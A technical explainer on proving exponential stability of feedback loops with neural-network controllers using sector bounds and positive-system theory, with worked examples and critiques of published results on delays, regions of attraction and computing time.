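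The sectors depend on the weights, so every training step changes them. Biazetto and colleagues alternate between updating the network and solving a semidefinite program for the certificate. Because this procedure alone does not guarantee stability, they recompute the sectors for the finished network and accept it only if all conditions hold. The network imitates a controller that solves an optimisation problem for every action. The network takes about 8 microseconds per action, and the controller takes 17 milliseconds.

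## Why do proofs of feedback stability need a sector bound?

In a feedback loop, the network's output changes the system that it measures, and the changed system supplies the network's next input. With a linear plant, the whole loop is

x′ = A·x + B·f(C·x).

The vector x contains the plant's states, and x′ contains their rates of change. The matrix A describes the plant without control, C turns the states into the network's inputs, and B determines how the network's output affects the states. Since f(0) = 0, the state x = 0 is a resting point. The loop is exponentially stable if the distance from this point shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential.

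With a linear controller f(z) = K·z, the loop is x′ = (A + BKC)·x, which is stable exactly when A + BKC is Hurwitz. For a nonnegative input z, the output of a network in the sector [Σ1, Σ2] equals K·z for some matrix K between Σ1 and Σ2, so at each moment the network behaves like a linear controller. But K changes as the state changes. Aizerman conjectured in 1949, for a single input and output, that the loop is stable if it is stable for every constant gain in the sector.

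### A changing gain can destabilise a loop

The conjecture is false in general. For example, when a mass moves on a spring with a little friction, its swings die out for every constant stiffness between 1 and 4. But the swings grow if the stiffness is 4 whenever the mass moves toward the centre and 1 whenever it moves away. Ignoring the small loss to friction, a unit mass released at distance 1 reaches the centre with speed 2, and the weaker spring then lets it travel out to distance 2. The swings double in size every time the mass crosses the centre.

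This gain depends on both the position and the direction of motion. A network always has the same gain at the same input, which makes a counterexample harder to construct, but counterexamples exist for fixed functions too. Drummond and colleagues note that the conjecture holds for plants with two states under some assumptions, and they cite counterexamples from 1966 onward. For one of these plants, the range of safe linear gains can be wider than the range safe for nonlinear functions by an arbitrarily large factor.

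### The version that holds for positive systems

In 2022 Drummond and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for loops whose states never become negative, with any number of inputs and outputs. It requires three things:

- B and C have no negative entries.
- A + BΣ1C is Metzler, so its off-diagonal entries are nonnegative.
- A + BΣ2C is Hurwitz.

The loop is then exponentially stable for every f in the sector and every nonnegative starting state. The proof requires checking only two matrices instead of the infinitely many gains between Σ1 and Σ2.

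The proof uses the lower limit to show that the states stay nonnegative. Suppose one state reaches zero while the others are still nonnegative. Its rate of change is then at least the sum of the other states, each multiplied by an off-diagonal entry of A + BΣ1C. No term in this sum is negative, so the state cannot fall below zero.

The upper limit makes the states decay. Since C·x is nonnegative, f(C·x) ≤ Σ2·C·x, and multiplying by the nonnegative matrix B preserves the inequality. With M = A + BΣ2C, this gives

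x′ ≤ M·x.

M is also Metzler, because its entries are at least as large as those of A + BΣ1C. For every matrix that is both Metzler and Hurwitz, there is a vector v of positive weights such that all entries of vᵀM are negative. The weighted total V = v·x therefore satisfies

V′ ≤ vᵀM·x ≤ −ε·V

for some ε > 0. V decays exponentially, and since it is a sum of nonnegative terms, so does every state. The same weights work for every gain in the sector, so it does not matter how the gain changes along the way.

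The last inequality requires limits that equal zero when z = 0. If the upper limit were Σ2·z + d, as with a linear relaxation bound, the proof would give only V′ ≤ −ε·V + v·B·d. This would guarantee that V falls to about v·B·d/ε, but not that it falls to zero.

No theorem can relax the Hurwitz condition for a given sector, because the sector contains the linear controller Σ2·z. If A + BΣ2C is not Hurwitz, that controller fails to stabilise the loop. Certifying more networks of this kind requires a tighter sector or other information about the network.

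Drummond and colleagues compared their test with older ones on three plants by finding the widest sector each could certify. The classical circle criterion, which also covers functions that change over time, allowed upper slopes of 0.92, 0.80 and 19.3. The new test allowed 0.92, 2.02 and 89.9. A method based on Zames–Falb multipliers gave practically the same values as the new test, but it requires solving a semidefinite program and works only for functions that have limited slopes and don't change over time.

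In *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited*, Proskurnikov, Davydov and Bullo (2022) derive the result from a more general theory in which the Lyapunov function is the square of a norm. If the norm is a weighted sum of absolute values, this function equals V² for nonnegative states. They also show that a sector condition gives convergence to the resting point, while a condition on the slope between any two inputs can give contraction, meaning that any two trajectories approach each other.

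### The published example

Montazeri Hedesh and Siami tested the tanh network with layers of 10, 15, 15 and 1 neurons on a plant with

A = [[−5, 1], [3, −5]], B = [0.5, 1],

where C is the identity matrix, so the network measures both states. Its reported sector is ±Γ with Γ = [2.75, 1.47]. The two matrices in the theorem are therefore

A − BΓ = [[−6.38, 0.27], [0.25, −6.47]]

A + BΓ = [[−3.63, 1.74], [5.75, −3.53]].

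The first is Metzler, and the second has eigenvalues −0.42 and −6.74, so the theorem proves stability.

The Lyapunov function V = x1 + 0.558·x2 decays at a rate of at least 0.42. If the upper limit on the network's output included an added constant of 0.1, the same calculation would show only that V falls to about 0.25.

We can also check stability by following a signal once around the loop. If the control input is held at 1, the plant's states settle at −A⁻¹B = [0.159, 0.295], which is its steady-state gain. The network can turn these states into an output of at most

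2.75 · 0.159 + 1.47 · 0.295 = 0.87.

If the product of the two gains in the feedback loop is below 1, a signal comes back smaller than it started. *A note on incremental stability of externally positive Lurie systems* (Drummond, Guiver and Turner, 2025) shows that for a stable, externally positive plant, a product below 1 is equivalent to the Hurwitz condition. With several outputs, the largest eigenvalue of the product of the two gain matrices replaces the product of the gains.

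A Lipschitz constant leads to a similar test, the small-gain condition, which requires the product of two norms to be below 1. The Euclidean norm of the plant's steady-state gain is 0.336.

| Bound on the network | Calculation | Result | Proves stability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row Γ, entry by entry | 2.75 · 0.159 + 1.47 · 0.295 | 0.87 | yes |
| Euclidean norm of Γ | 3.12 · 0.336 | 1.05 | no |
| Published product of norms | 6.45 · 0.336 | 2.16 | no |

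The stability proof works with the row Γ but fails with only its norm. Γ gives more weight to the first state, while the control input affects the second state more. The norm doesn't record which state has more weight, so a proof that uses it must assume that the network is most sensitive to the state that the control input affects most.

The advantage in this example is small, and it depends on the reported row. With the row [0.83, 1.19], which matches the matrices printed in the paper, both tests succeed, the entrywise test with 0.48 and the norm test with 0.49. A tight Lipschitz constant would also be enough, because if the network closely imitates its regulator, the true constant is about 0.17 and the norm test gives 0.06.

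The difference can be much larger with several inputs and outputs. Drummond and colleagues construct a plant and a bound on the controller with

G = [[a, 1], [0, a]] and Δ = [[1, c], [0, 1]],

where G is the plant's steady-state gain and a is between 0 and 1. The largest eigenvalue of GΔ is a for every c, so the entrywise test always succeeds. The product of the norms grows without limit as c increases. The entry c describes an influence of the second measurement on the first control input, but nothing leads from the first channel back to the second. The influence therefore never completes a loop, however strong it is, and the norms cannot register this.

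### Why the symmetric bound needs a stable plant

The sector ±Γ includes zero gain, the case where the controller is off, so any proof for the whole sector also proves that the plant is stable without control. The same conclusion follows from the matrix conditions that A − BΓC is Metzler and A + BΓC is Hurwitz. A is then Metzler, because its entries are at least as large as those of A − BΓC. Raising the entries of a Metzler matrix never lowers the largest real part of its eigenvalues. Since the entries of A are no larger than those of A + BΓC, A is also Hurwitz.

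Without control, the plant in the example has eigenvalues −3.27 and −6.73, so its states decay at a rate of at least 3.27. With the network, the proof guarantees a rate of only 0.42. The proof shows that the network is too weak to destabilise the plant, and it would also hold if the sign of every output were reversed. A network that closely imitates the regulator would raise the rate slightly, to about 3.4, but the symmetric bound cannot show this improvement.

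For such plants, a sector bound is not strictly necessary. Drummond and colleagues (2025) instead start from the same entrywise Lipschitz condition as Piengeon and Guiver. Their theorem requires a Hurwitz matrix A, a value below 1 in the gain test, and an externally positive plant, meaning one that starts at rest and responds to any nonnegative input with a nonnegative output. The states may be negative. The theorem covers starting states of any sign and extends to systems with biases. The published example passes the gain test with the same value, 0.87.

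The sector bound matters when the plant is unstable without control, because a proof must then use the fact that the controller acts in the right direction and is strong enough. A Lipschitz constant for f establishes neither fact, and neither do the bounds ±Γ.

### Certifying an unstable plant

Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues use local sectors for this purpose. Their example has

A = [[−7, 5], [6, 1]], B = [1, 2], C = [1, 1],

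so the network receives the sum of the two states. Without control, one eigenvalue is 3.78 and the states grow. With a constant gain σ, the matrix A + BσC has determinant −37 − 29·σ and off-diagonal entries 5 + σ and 6 + 2·σ. It is Hurwitz if σ is below −37/29, or about −1.276, and Metzler if σ is at least −3. The theorem therefore covers every controller whose sector lies between −3 and −1.276. A constant gain of −4 would also stabilise the plant, but it could drive the second state below zero, where the theorem does not apply.

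The trained network's local sector stays within these limits as long as its input y = x1 + x2 is between 0 and 12.2. This alone does not prove stability, because a trajectory that starts inside the range could leave it and reach inputs where the network is too weak. The proof also needs a set of starting states from which y never exceeds 12.2. This set is an estimate of the region of attraction, which contains all states from which the system returns to its resting point.

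The function V provides such an estimate. At the upper slope of −1.276, suitable weights are close to 1 and 2.4, so V = x1 + 2.4·x2 never increases while the sector is valid. Since y ≤ V and V ≤ 2.4·y, we get

y(t) ≤ V(t) ≤ V(0) ≤ 2.4·y(0).

So y never exceeds 12.2 if y(0) is at most 12.2/2.4 = 5.08. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues report a limit of 5.12 because they round 1/2.4 to 0.42.

Every nonnegative state with x1 + 2.4·x2 ≤ 12.2 also belongs to the region of attraction, because the same function V cannot increase and y never exceeds V. This triangle has 2.4 times the area of the one with x1 + x2 ≤ 5.08, and it contains states, such as (10, 0), that the published limit excludes.

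The published formula for the region is also not valid for every C. Suppose the network receives only the second state, so C = [0, 1]. A plant that starts with x2 = 0 has y(0) = 0 and satisfies the condition however large x1 is. But if the first state raises the second, a large enough x1 will push y out of the permitted range. The formula works in the example because both states have the same weight in C. For other plants with one measured output, one can require V(0) to be at most the largest permitted y times the smallest ratio vⱼ/cⱼ among the measured states.

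When the sector covers the whole range up to 12.2, the guaranteed decay is extremely slow, because the loop is almost at its stability limit at the upper slope of −1.276. Once y has fallen, the sector for the smaller range has a steeper upper slope, and the guaranteed decay is faster. At a gain of −2, for example, the guaranteed rate would be 2.1.

Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues also compute a region from a quadratic Lyapunov function. The part of it with nonnegative states has about 2.7 times the area of the triangle from V. But the region contains states such as (16, 0), where y is well above 12.2 and the sector no longer supports the proof. The algorithm checks only at sampled points whether the Lyapunov function decreases, so it does not prove stability for this larger region.

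### Delays and uncertain plants

Measurements and control signals often arrive late, and a delayed correction can make a stable loop oscillate. Montazeri and Siami extend the theorem to plants of the form

x′(t) = A₀·x(t) + A₁·x(t − τ) + B·f(C·x(t − τ)),

where τ is the delay. A₀ has to be Metzler and A₀ + A₁ + BΣ2C has to be Hurwitz. In addition, A₁ + BΣ1C must have no negative entries, including on the diagonal. The delay appears in none of these conditions, so a single test covers delays of every length.

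The proof adds a second term to V to count the effects of past states that have not yet reached the plant. These effects are all nonnegative, and the sum decreases whatever the delay is. This works only because the conditions let the controller cancel the delayed influence in A₁ but not outweigh it, so a late correction cannot push a state below zero.

In the example, the plant has three states, with A₀ = [[−8, 2, 1], [3, −10, 2], [1, 2, −8]], every entry of A₁ equal to 3, and every entry of B and C equal to 1. For a constant gain σ, the largest eigenvalue of A₀ + A₁ + BσC is 4 + 3σ. The plant is therefore unstable without control and needs a gain below −1.33 to be stable. The condition on A₁ also requires a gain of at least −3. For inputs up to 4.5, the network's sector is [−3, −2.44], which lies within the permitted range and reaches its lower limit. At the upper slope, the largest eigenvalue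 is −3.32.

The theorem also covers plants whose matrices are known only within intervals. Checking the smallest possible matrix with Σ1 and the largest with Σ2 is enough, because all the others lie between them. If every entry of A₀ and A₁ can be up to 0.5 larger than stated, the largest eigenvalue becomes 7 + 3·σ. For the network this is −0.32, so the loop still passes the test by a small margin.

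Montazeri and Siami leave out the region of attraction and refer to the earlier paper on local stability. That paper's argument does not apply directly, because V can rise temporarily when there is a delay. They even call the stability global in their theorem for delayed and uncertain plants, although the sector is local.

For this example, the box in which every state lies between 0 and 1.5 supplies the missing step. Suppose all states have been in this box for the past τ seconds, so that y has not exceeded 4.5. If a state reaches 1.5, the undelayed terms contribute at most −7.5 to its rate of change and the delayed terms at most (3 − 2.44) · 4.5 = 2.52. The state therefore falls, and no state can leave the box. The argument holds for every delay, and the same box works for the uncertain plant.

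### How much error in the plant can the proof tolerate?

Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues ask how far the plant's matrix can change before the proof fails. They replace A with A + DΔE, where the nonnegative matrices D and E determine which entries change and Δ is unknown. The smallest Δ that can destabilise the loop is its stability radius, for which they give the formula

r = 1 / ‖E·(A + BΣ2C)⁻¹·D‖.

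Only the upper slope matters, because the largest matrix in the family is closest to instability. If only the top-left entry of A can change in the two-state plant with Γ = [2.75, 1.47], the formula gives 0.80, so the proof still works when this entry rises from −5 to −4.2. Without a controller, the plant would tolerate a rise of 4.4. As with the decay rate, the symmetric bound can only weaken the guarantee relative to the plant alone.

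As printed, the paper's examples do not satisfy the theorem's conditions. One places the function −1.5·y + 0.01·y³ + sin(2·y) in the sector [−2, −0.48], but the function divided by y is about −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 near zero. The lower slope of −2 also makes three off-diagonal entries of the matrix negative, so the matrix is not Metzler. The other example is the network with the sector ±0.91. The plant's steady-state gain is 1.40, and 0.91 · 1.40 = 1.28 exceeds 1, so the Hurwitz condition fails. Misprints may be the cause, and they do not affect the formula, but the examples cannot be used as evidence for it.

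### Finding the sector by destabilising the loop

The paper on robust stability also proposes using this calculation in reverse to tighten a loose sector. The method simulates the loop with increasing values of Δ until the trajectories diverge, then computes the linear gain that would put the loop exactly at its stability limit for this Δ. This gain becomes the network's new upper slope. The method needs no access to the weights. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues call it "sound and complete" and say it gives the exact upper bound.

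A feedback loop containing a network with one input and one output can lose global stability at the same Δ as the linear loop with gain Σ2. This happens if the network's output reaches the upper line Σ2·y at some positive y. At that Δ, the network's loop has a second resting point with this value of y, and a trajectory that starts there never returns to zero.

But simulations cannot find this Δ reliably. They start from finitely many states and increase Δ in steps, so they can detect a loss of stability only at a larger Δ than the one where it first occurs. A larger Δ corresponds to a smaller gain, so the computed upper slope is then too low. This is unsafe because the network can exceed that slope.

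For example, suppose the plant is x′ = −x + f(x), where f(x) is 0.1·x up to x = 4, rises in a straight line to 2.5 at x = 5, and stays constant after that. The true upper slope is 0.5, and adding Δ·x with Δ = 0.5 creates a resting point at x = 5. But trajectories that start below 4 return to zero as long as Δ is below 0.9. An engineer who simulates only these would infer an upper slope of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

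The paper's figure contradicts the claim that the bound is sound, which would require the sector to contain every output of the network. The simulated loop becomes unstable at Δ = 3.15. The formula gives a slope of 0.25 for this value, and the plot shows the network's output outside the sector with that slope.

The formula's absolute value can also hide the sign of the gain. With the printed matrix A, the plant alone is stable for Δ up to 2.37. If the loop remains stable beyond this value, the controller must be helping to stabilize it, so the correct upper slope is negative. An output that always stays below −0.25·y lies entirely outside the sector ±0.25, which would explain the plot.

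### Computing time

The tests for positive systems need only matrix products and eigenvalues, while methods based on quadratic constraints, such as that of Yin and colleagues, solve a semidefinite program. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami, and later papers from the same group, report that the positive-system tests are much faster. Drummond and colleagues found an even larger difference in speed for a plant with 34 states, but they used a general bound on the controller instead of a particular network.

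| Task | Test for positive systems | Semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|
| Global stability, 10/10/1 network | 0.000025 s | 0.68 s |
| Local stability, unstable plant | 0.0005 s | 1.03 s |
| Uncertain plant with delay | 0.00006 s | 2.22 s |
| General bound, 34 states | 0.006 s | 2,567 s |

In the last row, the faster test certified the same largest bound as the slower one, 1.87. A norm-based test took 492 seconds and reached only 1.44. This row is the strongest evidence for the speed advantage because the plant is large enough for the time to matter. For a small controller that an engineer checks once, one second is usually acceptable.

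The other comparisons are less evenly matched. In the local example, the quadratic-constraint method certified a smaller region than the sector method, but its region includes states of either sign. The quadratic-constraint method also solves a more general problem, because it does not require a positive system.

For the delayed plant, Montazeri and Siami built the competing method themselves by extending the discrete-time method of Yin and colleagues to delays and uncertain plants. Their extension found no certificate for one of two combinations of time step and delay. The matrix inequality in their paper can never hold, because the delay adds a positive term to a block that must be negative. Their code presumably differs from the printed version, but the failure is weak evidence against quadratic constraints in general.

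### Which systems are positive?

The conditions on B, C and A + BΣ1C suit systems in which amounts move between compartments, such as water in connected tanks or a drug in different parts of the body. The amount in one compartment can raise the amount in another, but no amount can fall below zero.

The theorem's conditions exclude most mechanical systems in their usual coordinates. The position of a moving mass changes at a rate equal to its velocity. If neither may be negative, the position can never decrease, so the mass cannot return to zero from a positive position. The matrix conditions also conflict for a mass on a spring of stiffness k with a controller that measures position and velocity. The Metzler condition requires the controller's slope with respect to position to be at least k, but the Hurwitz condition requires it to be below k. No sector satisfies both, so the theorem cannot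 certify any controller for this system, even one that stabilizes it. The same conflict rules out the inverted pendulum that Yin and colleagues use as a test case.

With the symmetric sector that Montazeri Hedesh and Siami use, A always has to be Metzler. They describe their assumption as less restrictive because it requires only the complete loop to be positive. This is correct for a general sector, where A need not be Metzler because a controller with a positive lower slope can compensate for its negative entries.

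Even for a suitable plant, the theorem covers only starting states with no negative entries. A tanh network without biases gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so the trajectory from −x is the trajectory from x with its signs reversed, and the proof extends to states with no positive entries. It does not extend to states with mixed signs, such as one tank above its target level and another below. The theorem with the entrywise Lipschitz condition can cover these states too if the plant is stable without control, but the local sector provides no such guarantee for an unstable plant.
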